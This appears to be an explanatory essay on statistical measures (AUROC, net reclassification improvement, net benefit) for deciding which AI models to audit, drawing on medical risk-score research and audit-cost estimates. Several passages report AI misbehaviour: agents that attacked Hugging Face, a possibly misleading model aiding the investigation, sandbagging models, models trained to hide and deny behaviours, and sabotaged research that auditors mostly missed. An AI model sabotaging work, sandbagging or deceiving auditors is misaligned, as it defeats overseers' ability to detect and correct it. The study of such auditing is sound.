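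An organization that selects models by estimated risk rather than by rank also has to check calibration, which the AUROC does not measure. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimated probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged.

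## Reclassification tables and net reclassification improvement

A reclassification table shows how many models change audit status under a new rule, separately for hazardous and sound ones. In the example with 1,000 models, the counts are:

| | Flagged by both rules | Old rule only | New rule only | Neither rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models | 27 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 50 |
| Sound models | 95 | 25 | 65 | 765 | 950 |
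| All models | 122 | 28 | 74 | 776 | 1,000 |
| Share hazardous | 22.1% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 5% |

Switching from the old rule to the new one changes the audit status of 102 models. It adds 74 audits and removes 28, for a net increase of only 46. Nine of the added models and three of the dropped ones are hazardous, so the new rule detects six more hazardous models overall. An organization that switches would stop auditing three hazardous models that it now catches.

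The last row shows that the 28 audits the organization drops would have found a hazardous model 10.7% of the time, while the 74 it adds find one 12.2% of the time. These rates are so close that most of the gain must come from doing more audits rather than from replacing poor choices with better ones. Likewise, the earlier estimate from bell curves attributed four of the six extra detections to the additional audits.

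The same cells can be used to check calibration. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) describes this check for medical risk scores. The evaluator compares the share of hazardous models in each cell with the average risk that each score assigned to the models in that cell. Suppose both rules flag models above a 10% risk. Then the old score put the 74 added models below 10% and the new score put them above it. Since 12.2% of them were hazardous, the result favors the new score. Of the 28 dropped models, 10.7% were hazardous, which slightly favors the old score, but three hazardous models are too few to be sure. Cook recommends at least four risk groups for this check, so that the cases within each group have similar risks.

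If the "old rule only" and "new rule only" columns contain only zeros, the signal has no value for selecting audits, however much it raises the AUROC.

Reclassifying many models isn't evidence that a new rule is better. According to *Comparing Two Risk Models* (Kerr, 2021), Cook originally proposed in 2007 that a new marker is useful if it reclassifies many people, regardless of whether they move in the right direction. In the example, picking 150 models at random would change the status of about 255 models, two and a half times as many as the new rule does.

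### Net reclassification improvement

In 2008, the statistician Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed a measure that counts the direction of each move. "Up" means a move to a higher risk category and "down" a move to a lower one. With only two categories, flagged and not flagged, moving up means gaining an audit. The net reclassification improvement is

NRI = (share of hazardous models moved up − share moved down) + (share of sound models moved down − share moved up)

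Medical researchers call the first bracket the event NRI and the second the nonevent NRI. In the example, the event NRI is (9 − 3)/50 = 0.12 for the hazardous models and the nonevent NRI is (25 − 65)/950 = −0.042 for the sound ones. Their sum, the NRI, is 0.078.

With two categories, the first part is the rise in the detection rate, and the second is the rise in the false-flag rate with a minus sign. An evaluator who has both rates for each rule can therefore calculate the NRI without a reclassification table. This is one reason Kerr, a biostatistician and longstanding critic of the measure, argues that researchers don't need special metrics to compare two risk scores. They can calculate a measure they care about for each score and take the difference.

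Kerr also points out that readers often mistake the NRI for a proportion. It is the sum of two shares with different denominators and can range from −2 to 2, so an NRI of 0.078 does not mean that the new rule improved the status of a net 7.8% of models. In the example, the NRI is positive even though only 34 models moved in the right direction (nine hazardous ones up and 25 sound ones down) and 68 moved in the wrong direction.

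The measure remains popular despite these problems. Kerr counts about 5,000 citations of the 2008 paper, and Heller (2022), in *A Modified Net Reclassification Improvement Statistic*, counts more than 800 in the medical database PubMed between 2019 and 2021. The NRI was designed for medicine, and the disputes about it also apply when auditors of AI models use it.

### The exchange rate that nobody chose

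The NRI is positive despite the 68 wrong moves because each hazardous model counts for 1/50 and each sound model for 1/950. One extra detection therefore offsets 19 extra false flags. The figure of 19 is the ratio of sound to hazardous models, not the organization's judgment of how much a detection is worth. If 1% of models were hazardous, one detection would offset 99 false flags, and if 20% were, it would offset four.

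The new rule produces 40 extra false flags and six extra detections, or about 6.7 false flags per extra detection. An organization willing to accept nine per extra detection should adopt the rule, but one willing to accept only five should not, at least with this threshold, even though the NRI is 0.078 for both.

Because the NRI weights detections so heavily relative to false alarms, an organization can often raise it by doing more audits, without any new signal. If the bell-curve assumption holds, lowering the old score's threshold to flag 196 models would select, on average, 33.6 hazardous models and 162.4 sound ones. That gives an NRI of about 0.03 relative to the old rule, roughly a third of what the new rule achieves. Lowering the threshold further would raise the NRI to a maximum of about 0.04, at roughly 268 audits.

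This problem disappears if both rules use the same number of audits. Each additional hazardous model on the list then replaces a sound one, so the two parts of the NRI always have the same sign. If the new rule found two more hazardous models with the same 150 audits, the NRI would be 2/50 + 2/950, or 0.042, and no exchange rate could make the old rule better. An organization with a fixed audit capacity can therefore ignore the objection about weights, but it has little use for the NRI, since it can just count the hazardous models on each list.

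*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains that Pencina and colleagues, who defend the measure, later recommended setting the cutoff at the event rate when no other cutoff is obvious. The NRI then has a consistent interpretation, because a cutoff at 5% risk, for example, already implies that one detection is worth 19 false flags. Cook adds that this version of the NRI equals the difference between the two scores' maximum values of (detection rate minus false-flag rate).

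However, few organizations would choose that cutoff. In the example, it would mean those 268 audits instead of 150. Cook gives a similar example from the Women's Health Study, where the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%. A cutoff at that average would classify about 28% of the women as high risk, while the guideline she cites recommends statins from a risk of 7.5%. For a condition that affects one person in 2,000, the cutoff would imply that missing a case is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Cook notes that a score would also have to be very precise to tell people apart at such low risks. The same would be true for hazards that only a handful of AI models have.

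### Light audits and full audits

Some organizations have more than two options. They might not audit models with a risk below 3%, give those between 3% and 10% a light audit, and give the rest a full one. The NRI formula is the same. Moving from "no audit" to either "light audit" or "full audit" counts as one move up, although Cook mentions a version that weights moves by the number of categories.

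Kerr discusses a medical example with these same cutoffs. In a 2010 study, Polonsky and colleagues added a measurement of calcium in the heart's arteries to a standard score for coronary heart disease. The combined score put 26% of participants in a different category. Among the 209 people who went on to have a coronary event, 71 moved up and 24 moved down, for an event NRI of 0.23. Among the 5,669 who did not, 790 moved down and 657 moved up, for a nonevent NRI of 0.02. Both parts are positive, so the calcium measurement seems to have helped both groups.

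The counts in each category are less reassuring. They are for people without an event, who correspond to sound models:

| Risk category | Old score | With calcium measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% (no audit) | 3,689 | 4,003 | +314 |
| 3% to 10% (light audit) | 1,732 | 1,262 | −470 |
| Above 10% (full audit) | 248 | 404 | +156 |

If these were AI models, the organization would do 470 fewer light audits of sound models and 156 more full ones. If a full audit costs more than about three times as much as a light one, the organization would spend more on sound models than before. The nonevent NRI would still be positive, because it gives a saved light audit and an added full audit equal weight.

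The NRI also depends on the number and position of the cutoffs. In this study, it would be 0.08 with a single cutoff at 3% and 0.16 with a single cutoff at 10%, and it is 0.25 with both. The risk estimates are identical in all three cases. Cook therefore advises researchers to fix the categories in advance and, ideally, to base them on how much harm each kind of error does.

In medicine, the categories often come from treatment guidelines, which change. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* cites a guideline that divides the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease at 6% and 20%. *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score for Asian and American Indian* uses 7.5% and 20% for a closely related risk. Readers can't meaningfully compare NRIs from studies with different cutoffs. AI developers have no shared guideline, so their NRIs would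 be even harder to compare.

Another variation is to calculate the NRI only for borderline cases. This might suit an organization that plans to run an expensive signal only on models whose old score is close to the threshold. Cook warns that this "conditional" NRI can be large even when the changes are random. One reason is that, even within a borderline group, hazardous models tend to have higher old scores than sound ones. Random changes will therefore move a larger share of the hazardous models above the group's range and a larger share of the sound ones below it. Researchers have developed a correction, but it requires data on models across the whole range of risk.

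### Counting every change in the score

Evaluators often have no agreed risk categories, especially early in a signal's development. Pencina and colleagues introduced the continuous NRI for such cases. It uses the same formula but counts any rise in estimated risk as "up" and any fall as "down", so a model that goes from 2% to 2.1% counts as much as one that goes from 2% to 60%.

The continuous NRI doesn't shrink when the old score is already good. The signal in the earlier comparison of three old scores has an AUROC of 0.68 alone and is independent of the old score within each group. Adding it to any of the three to make a calibrated new score raises the estimated risk of 63% of hazardous models and lowers it for the other 37%. The shares are reversed for sound models, so the continuous NRI is about 0.51 in all three cases. But the gains in AUROC and detection shrink as the old score gets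 stronger.

This makes the continuous NRI a measure of how strongly the signal is associated with hazard, given the old score, not of how much the signal improves the choice of audits. Cook reports that Pencina and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. They found that the continuous NRI follows the odds ratio, a standard measure of association, when the new marker has a bell-shaped distribution. Cook writes that it can behave erratically with other distributions.

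Many signals for AI audits would have other distributions. Suppose a screen of training data raises an alarm for 10% of hazardous models and 1% of sound ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is hazardous by ten, which raises a 2% risk to 17% and probably puts the model on the audit list. Every model without an alarm, including 90% of the hazardous ones, gets a slightly lower estimated risk. The hazardous part of the continuous NRI is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, the sound part is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the total is only 0.18. Ranking signals by continuous NRI would place this screen well below the signal with 0.51. Yet an organization might value the screen more, because its few alarms are strong enough to change decisions.

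### How a useless signal can get a high NRI

The most serious objection to the continuous NRI is that a signal with no information can appear to improve the score. As an extreme example, suppose an organization adds random noise to its old score and refits it. The refitted score raises the estimated risk of each of the 150 flagged models by 0.17 percentage points and lowers that of each of the other 850 by 0.03 points. The average estimated risk is still 5%, the ranking is the same, and the same 150 models go to audit.

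However, 30 hazardous models move up and 20 move down, while 120 sound models move up and 830 move down. The continuous NRI is 10/50 + 710/950, or 0.95, almost twice that of the informative signal above. The NRI is positive because most models with high old scores move up, and hazardous models are more common among them. It therefore credits the new score with information that the old score already contained.

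A real refit won't produce such neat changes, but estimating an extra coefficient from limited data tends to make the new predictions slightly too extreme, which has a similar effect. In simulations that Kerr presents, adding a useless marker on average lowered the AUROC but gave a positive continuous NRI. Heller summarizes earlier simulations by Kerr and colleagues (2014) and Pepe and colleagues (2014 and 2015), in which a standard significance test wrongly accepted useless markers up to 63% of the time. The problem remained when the researchers fitted the scores on one dataset and tested them on another, so holding out some audited models for testing, the usual protection against overfitting, is not enough.

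Statisticians explain this by saying that the NRI is not a "proper scoring rule". With a proper scoring rule, no set of risk estimates can do better, on average, than the true risks. Jørgen Hilden and Thomas Gerds argued in 2014 that measures like the NRI can therefore reward poorly calibrated scores, and that recalibrating them may not solve every problem. Leening and colleagues replied that maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting risk scores, automatically makes the average estimated risk match the observed frequency, so Hilden and Gerds's example did not apply. They also stressed that researchers should make sure scores are calibrated before judging what a marker adds.

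The first part of this reply doesn't successfully defend the continuous NRI, because the average risk in the random-noise example is exactly right. The second part is sound advice, but a calibration check would have to detect errors of 0.17 percentage points or less to reveal the problem, and no check could do that with 50 hazardous models.

The two-category version is much less sensitive to such small shifts, because they change the category only of models right next to the threshold. Larger calibration errors can still distort it. If the new score overstates every model's risk, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which alone produced an NRI of 0.03.

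The continuous version weights all hazardous models equally and all sound models equally. Heller proposes a modified version for logistic regression (the usual method for fitting a risk score to a yes-or-no outcome), which weights each model by the difference between its outcome and its old estimated risk. A hazardous model that moves up counts for 0.98 if its old risk was 2%, but only for 0.20 if its old risk was 80%, because its old score was already high. If the old score in the example is calibrated among both flagged and unflagged models, these weights cancel out and the modified NRI of the random noise is zero.

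In large samples, the modified NRI is proportional to the average absolute difference between the old and new risk estimates. Heller applied it to 418 men with metastatic prostate cancer. Adding testosterone levels to the other markers changed the estimated chance of surviving two years by 2.2 percentage points on average. The modified test showed no sign that testosterone made a real contribution, although the original test had narrowly shown one. Adding a count of tumor cells in the blood changed the estimates by 9.5 points on average. Heller acknowledges that the modified measure still leaves out thresholds, costs and benefits, and recommends it for developing scores rather than for deciding whether to use them. An AI developer could use it to screen candidate signals, but would still have to check whether any of them changes which models get audited.

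### PreOpNet

A study of surgical risk shows how much versions of net reclassification improvement can differ on the same data. In *Electrocardiographic Deep Learning for Predicting Post-Procedural Mortality*, Ouyang, Theurer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, PreOpNet, to estimate a patient's risk from an electrocardiogram taken before a procedure. They compared it with the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, a simple score that counts risk factors such as heart failure and insulin use. One outcome was a major cardiac event, which included death, heart attack and cardiac arrest and followed 140 of the 5,929 procedures in the test data.

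For this outcome, PreOpNet had an AUROC of 0.77 and the index had one of 0.63. The continuous NRI was 0.53 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.68), which suggests a large improvement. But when Ouyang and colleagues divided the patients into high and low risk, the NRI was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.18 that includes zero. The reclassification table makes it possible to work out what happened in each group:

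| | High risk under both | Index only | PreOpNet only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac event | 24 | 33 | 26 | 57 | 140 |
| No event | 185 | 948 | 301 | 4,355 | 5,789 |

Of the 140 patients with an event, PreOpNet moved 26 to a higher risk category than the index did and 33 to a lower one, so the event NRI is −0.05. Among patients without an event, it moved 647 more down than up, so the nonevent NRI is 0.11. The total NRI is positive, at 0.06, even though PreOpNet detected fewer events than the index (50 versus 57).

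That loss doesn't make PreOpNet worse. It flagged 536 procedures and the index flagged 1,190, so it avoided about 92 false flags for each additional event it missed. Many hospitals might accept that tradeoff, but they would need to see both the missed events and the avoided false flags to decide.

The cutoff also accounts for much of the result. Ouyang and colleagues describe it in the text as the top 15% of PreOpNet's scores, but the table uses a risk cutoff of 8%, which only 9% of the procedures exceeded. For the top 15%, they report a detection rate of 41% and a false-flag rate of 12%. The index, as used in the table, has the same detection rate but a false-flag rate of 20%. With the top 15% flagged, PreOpNet would therefore do better than the index for patients without an event and about equally well for those with one.

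The table has two further limitations. It compares PreOpNet with the index, not the index with a combination of both, so it shows the effect of replacing the old score rather than adding to it. Its test patients also came from the same hospital as PreOpNet's training data. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of the field, criticizes the study for not testing the index in the outside hospitals where it tested PreOpNet, and argues that this put the index at a disadvantage.

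### Reporting and weighting the two parts

Critics and defenders of the NRI agree that researchers should report its two parts separately. Cook says they should always do so, and Margaret Pepe, one of the main critics, considers the separate parts more relevant to clinical practice than the sum. In the invented example, researchers would report that the detection rate rises by 12 percentage points and the false-flag rate by 4.2. They should also give the counts, so that readers know 4.2% of sound models means 40 audits. Even so, *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* finds large differences in how researchers use, present and interpret the measure.

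A second remedy is to use only categories that correspond to actions. If models at 4% and 8% risk receive the same treatment, a boundary at 5% adds moves to the NRI that don't change any decision. An organization that either audits a model or doesn't needs only one boundary, at the audit threshold.

If the organization wants a single number, it can choose the weights itself. Chambless and colleagues proposed a weighted version:

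weighted NRI = *w* × (hazardous part) + (1 − *w*) × (sound part)

The original NRI is twice this value at *w* = 0.5. In the example, the new rule scores better if *w* is above 0.26 and worse if it is below. Because *w* applies to shares rather than numbers of models, its value must depend on prevalence. To count one detection as worth nine false flags, the organization would set *w* to 0.32 at a prevalence of 5%, but to 0.08 at a prevalence of 1%. With two categories and weights chosen this way, the measure always ranks the rules in the same order as net benefit, which is easier to interpret.

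### Excess audit cost and audit risk

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) build a similar table, without adding its parts together, to compare two systems that decide which of a model's predictions a human expert should check. They call this "auditing", although it concerns single predictions and not whole models. Their "audit cost" is a correct prediction that goes to the expert, which corresponds to a false flag, and their "audit risk" is a wrong prediction that doesn't, which corresponds to a missed model.

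Their table has 16 cells instead of the eight in the example above because the two systems use different classifiers, so one can be right about a case and the other wrong. When an organization chooses AI models to audit, the score it uses doesn't affect whether a model is hazardous or sound, so only the eight cells in which both classifiers are right or both are wrong have a counterpart in audit selection.

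In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. The baseline system combined 100 of these versions, and the candidate systems used 1 to 30. The table gives the share of test cases in which a candidate did better or worse than the baseline.

| Outcome compared with the baseline | One version | 10 versions | 30 versions |
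|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | 73.1% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Lower audit cost | 16.6% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Higher audit cost | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Lower audit risk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Higher audit risk | 4.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

(The remaining cases, at most 1.3%, are ones in which the classifiers disagreed and the costs and risks were either unchanged or moved in opposite directions.)

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the single version saves expert time mainly by letting more errors through. The NRI would support this conclusion. The single version sent the expert a net 41% fewer of the cases that both classifiers got wrong and a net 14% fewer of those that both got right, which gives an NRI of about −0.27. The single version seems better if only better and worse outcomes are counted, since it improved on the baseline in 16.7% of cases and did worse in 8.9%. But the 4.7% of cases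 with a higher audit risk, though a small share of all cases, are a large part of the errors that the expert was supposed to catch.

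## What a false flag and a missed model cost

Banerjee and colleagues counted unnecessary expert checks and missed errors separately, and did not say how many checks are justified to catch one error. An organization that selects AI models for audit has to decide this, because most new signals change both the number of false flags and the number of missed models. To decide, it needs to estimate the loss from a false flag and from a missed model.

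### The costs of a false flag

The most visible loss from auditing a sound model is the auditors' time and computing. An organization can measure both if auditors log their hours and label their computing jobs by model. It should average only the audits that found nothing, since auditors probably spend longer on a model once they have a hazard to confirm.

An audit can also delay a release or keep a customer waiting for a fine-tuned model. Only the days added to the schedule count, because auditors can often work while other preparations continue. If a customer's model would bring in $5,000 a day and an audit delays it by three weeks, the delay costs $105,000. Some customers may also move to another developer. The organization could check this by comparing how often customers leave after a flag with how often they leave without one.

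When auditors have no spare time, a false flag displaces another audit, and its cost is the loss that audit would have averted on average. Suppose the next model in line has an 8% chance of being hazardous, and finding the hazard would avert a loss ten times the cost of an audit. If audits always find the hazard, the false flag costs 0.8 times as much as an audit. The organization shouldn't add the auditors' salaries to this figure, since it pays them whichever model they examine.

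Finally, reviewers may stop taking flags seriously if most of them prove empty. *AI Monitoring*, from the health care improvement organization IHI, describes a tool that predicts which heart failure patients will return to the hospital. The tool's AUROC passed the usual standard, but most of its high-risk alerts were wrong. *AI Monitoring* warns that if only one or two of ten alerts in a week are right, the care team will quickly learn to ignore them. That is a judgment rather than a measurement. A team that spends weeks on one AI model is also less likely to dismiss a flag than a busy nurse is. But the old rule in the example with 1,000 models is also right only two times in ten. An organization could test for this problem by occasionally adding a model with a planted hazard to the audit queue and checking whether auditors find the hazard less often after a long run of empty audits.

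### Published costs of audits and evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, gives the broadest price estimates. It defines four levels of assurance and describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the computing bill for an inquiry by METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports how long a team spent looking for sandbagging models, which underperform on purpose.

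Automated evaluations are cheaper. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for tests of AI agents, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports how much computing a large set of test questions requires.

| Examination | Reported cost | What it bought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-assurance audit | $300,000–$600,000 | A few weeks to a few months of work that relies heavily on the company's own statements | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
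| Moderate-assurance audit | $1 million or more | Several months of work, based mainly on direct evidence | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| High-assurance audit | Several million dollars a year | Continuous access to the company's activities | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Hugging Face investigation | About $400,000 in computing | An analysis of about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages | TNW |
| Trial search for sandbagging | 40 person-hours | A probability of sandbagging for each of five models | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* |
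| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine tests | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | One agent's attempts to replicate 20 research papers | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| GAIA | $7.80–$2,829 | One agent's results on a set of general-assistant tasks | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
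| ADeLe question battery | A few to thousands of GPU-hours | One model's answers to 16,108 questions | *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* |

The $400,000 figure for the Hugging Face investigation covers computing but not labor. beSpacific's repost of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for free, and they presumably cost it less than the list price. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, adds that the team took no payment and studied almost only the week of July 7–13. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the resulting analysis ran to 91 pages. However, the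 investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even with that much computing, the investigation gave only a partial answer about one incident.

Most prices for automated tests cover a single run. Agents' results vary so much between runs that a reliable evaluation may need several, and running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Checking a test for faults can be much cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* estimates that an AI agent can check a 500-task test for $200 to $400, which is a small expense if a faulty test is causing the false flags.

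An organization pays for a risk signal on every model but for an audit only on flagged ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use the same structure to price two-stage filters for dangerous prompts:

total cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

In the example, the old rule flags 15% of models. If an audit costs $500,000, audits cost $75,000 per model screened, and running a $9,500 test on every model would add about 13%. A probe would add far less, since Cunningham and colleagues report that a separate classifier added about 25% to computing in one case and a probe added almost nothing. For most signals, then, the cost of the signal matters much less than the cost of the audits it leads to. The new rule's 46 additional audits would cost $23 million, or about $3.8 million for each additional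 hazardous model sent to audit.

### What a correct flag is worth

A correct flag has value only if the auditors find the hazard and someone acts on it. Its value is the loss the action prevents, which is usually smaller than all the harm the model could do, because the model may never cause harm, other safeguards may stop it, or the response may only reduce the damage. The organization should subtract from this value the cost of the response, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release.

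The Hugging Face attack shows why the cost of a missed model is hard to estimate. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. That excludes Hugging Face's losses. A developer that counts only its own losses will audit too few models from society's point of view. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that he regards constant monitoring of agents' logs as basic practice. If such monitoring would have stopped the attack without an audit, an earlier audit would have averted little of the loss.

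Past incidents are also a poor guide to worse ones. The security experts Fortune consulted worried about a similar attack on a hospital or a financial institution, and nobody can estimate the average damage from such attacks using past cases.

### Deriving the risk threshold

Let *C* be the cost of an audit, including any delay it causes, and *L* the loss avoided when the auditors find a hazard and someone acts on it. Let *s* be the chance that an audit of a hazardous model finds the hazard, and *r* the estimated risk that a model is hazardous.

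The organization pays *C* whatever the auditors find. It averts *L* only if the model is hazardous, which has probability *r*, and the audit then succeeds, which has probability *s*. Compared with leaving the model alone, the average gain is

*r* × *s* × *L* − *C*

This is positive when *r* exceeds the risk threshold *t*:

*t* = *C* / (*s* × *L*)

If finding a hazard averts a loss ten times the cost of an audit, a perfect audit is worthwhile when the model has at least a 10% chance of being hazardous. If audits find only 60% of hazards, that threshold rises to 16.7%. Fewer models are then worth auditing, because each audit averts less loss on average.

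The threshold *t* also determines how many false flags one correct flag is worth. A false flag costs *C*, and a correct flag brings a net benefit of *sL* − *C* on average, so one correct flag is worth (1 − *t*)/*t* false ones. With *L* = 10*C*, that is nine if audits are perfect and five if *s* is 0.6. The new rule in the example adds 6.7 false flags per extra detection, so it is worth adopting if audits are perfect but not if *s* is 0.6.

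### How often audits find the hazard

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to *s* for automated audits. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

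With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many text openings for the suspect model to continue. If *L* = 10*C*, the threshold is 28% with ordinary chat access and 17% with the best tool. Some tools lowered the agent's success rate, one of them to 22.3%.

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had created the hazard. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions of it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. An organization should therefore estimate *s* for the hazards that a new signal would add to the audit list. If the signal mainly catches models with hazards that auditors can't confirm, its extra detections are worth little. But a signal can also raise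 *s* by showing auditors where to look, as when a screen of training data identifies suspicious examples.

AuditBench doesn't measure how often auditors wrongly accuse a sound model, because all of its models had a planted behavior. Three of the five models in the sandbagging trial were sound, and the team gave all three a low probability of sandbagging. The team found strong evidence against one of the two sandbagging models, though repeated tests did not consistently confirm that evidence. It had only a raised suspicion of the other.

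*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger test of human auditors. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and sabotaged new attempts at most of them, producing ten honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience did 104 audits, with 90 minutes of active work on each. They could use AI assistants, read the full research record and run experiments with unlimited computing. They knew that about half of the records were sabotaged.

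The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. It was 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after an hour, but this improvement is uncertain too. When Shenoy and colleagues counted a stated probability of 50% or more as a flag, the auditors flagged the record in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records (55%) and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (35%). If only 1% of records were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, 1.6% of flagged records would be sabotaged, hardly more than the 1% expected in a random selection.

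Identifying what was wrong was harder still. The sabotaged records contained 33 planted problems, which gave the auditors 155 chances in total to identify one. After 90 minutes they had fully identified 27, partly identified 14 and missed 114, or 74%. For 16 of the 33 problems, no auditor gave even a partly correct diagnosis. Dividing the time among more people might help. On the major problems, with half credit for partial answers, three auditors working 30 minutes each scored 39% when their reports were pooled, while one auditor working 90 minutes scored 25%. That gain depends on someone being able to pick out the correct diagnoses from the pooled reports.

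The best AI auditors may already do better than people. Although Claude Fable 5.1 could not run experiments, it fully identified 32% of the problems, compared with 17% for the human auditors, and had an AUROC of 0.73. But the intervals for its differences from the human auditors include zero on both measures.

One person created all of the sabotage, and the auditors examined research records rather than AI models, so these rates don't give *s* for a model audit. The study is still evidence that auditors with generous access can miss most of what they are looking for, and that false alarms can be common.

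### Audits that accuse sound models

The formula for the threshold assumes that auditors never mistake a sound model for a hazardous one. If they do so with probability *u*, and the needless response costs *D*, the threshold becomes

*t* = (*C* + *uD*) / (*sL* + *uD*)

With *L* = 10*C*, *D* = 5*C*, *s* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.1, the threshold is 23% instead of 16.7%.

The risk at which an audit is worthwhile also has an upper limit, because an organization can respond to a high risk by adding safeguards or restricting the model at once, without waiting for an audit. With the same *L* and *D*, a perfect audit is the best choice for risks between 10% and 80%. Above 80%, treating the model as hazardous right away is better.

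An audit at this price would never be the best choice at the accuracy Shenoy and colleagues measured with their 50% cutoff. The organization should leave the model alone if the risk is below 33% and act without an audit if it is higher. A 90-minute review costs far less than a model audit, but even a free audit with this accuracy would help only for risks between about 24% and 42%. More accurate audits would widen this range, so part of an audit budget may be better spent on improving audits than on doing more of them.

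### The dispute over very large losses

Some people argue that an organization should accept almost any number of false flags when a hazard could kill many people. If an audit costs $500,000, finds 60% of hazards and would avert a $10 billion loss by finding one, it is worth its cost when the chance of a hazard is above about 0.008%. One correct flag would then justify the cost of about 12,000 false ones. On this view, worrying about yield saves little money and risks a catastrophe.

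The table shows how much the threshold depends on *L*. The audit costs come from *Frontier AI Auditing*. They are the low end of its estimate for limited assurance and its starting price for moderate assurance. The losses are illustrative.

| Audit cost | Loss averted | Threshold if *s* = 1 | If *s* = 0.6 | If *s* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $3 million | 10% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| $300,000 | $30 million | 1% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
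| $300,000 | $1 billion | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| $1 million | $3 million | 33.3% | 55.6% | 95.2% |
| $1 million | $30 million | 3.3% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.29% |

In the table, *C* and *s* each change the threshold by a factor of about three, and *L* changes it by a factor of more than 300. Critics of the argument from large losses say that *L* is also the number organizations know least about. If a hazard would usually cause a loss of $1 million but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $10 billion, the average loss is about $101 million. With *C* = $500,000 and *s* = 0.6, the threshold is then 0.8%. If the chance of the extreme loss is 0.1% instead, the threshold is 7.6%. No evidence available today can distinguish these two cases. This uncertainty makes a precise threshold hard to defend, but it doesn't justify ignoring the extreme loss, which makes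 up most of the average in both cases.

Auditors may also be least likely to find the most harmful hazards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a limited-assurance audit can't detect capabilities that take sophisticated methods to elicit. If a hazard is 100 times as harmful but auditors are only a tenth as likely to find it, the threshold falls by a factor of ten rather than 100.

The strongest reply is that trained auditors are scarce, and more money won't produce many of them within a few months. If the auditors are fully occupied, each false flag displaces the audit of another model, which could be the one that causes the catastrophe. A larger *L* then raises the loss from a false flag as much as the value of a correct one. If *L* is the same for every model, multiplying it by 1,000 doesn't change which 150 models an organization should audit.

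An organization can partly choose its audit capacity. It can train auditors, automate more of their work, or hold back releases until someone has examined the models. Supporters of more auditing can make a good argument for a bigger audit budget on these grounds, but yield still matters in deciding how to use the existing budget.

When models differ in how large a loss they could cause, the organization should rank them by *r* × *s* × *L* rather than by risk alone. If auditors are equally likely to find the hazard in both, a model with a 2% risk and a possible loss of $1 billion should come before one with a 20% risk and a possible loss of $10 million.

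## Net benefit: weighing extra detections against extra false flags

Once an organization knows how many false flags it would accept for one correct flag, it can measure both in the same units and give each rule a single figure, its net benefit:

net benefit = (correct flags − false flags × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of models screened

As before, *t* is the risk threshold. The exchange rate, *t*/(1 − *t*), is the harm of a false flag divided by the benefit of a correct one.

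Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, cite an 1884 article by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for the idea of net benefit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, based a method for comparing medical risk scores on it. They wanted a measure that included the consequences of decisions but needed only the data used to test the scores.

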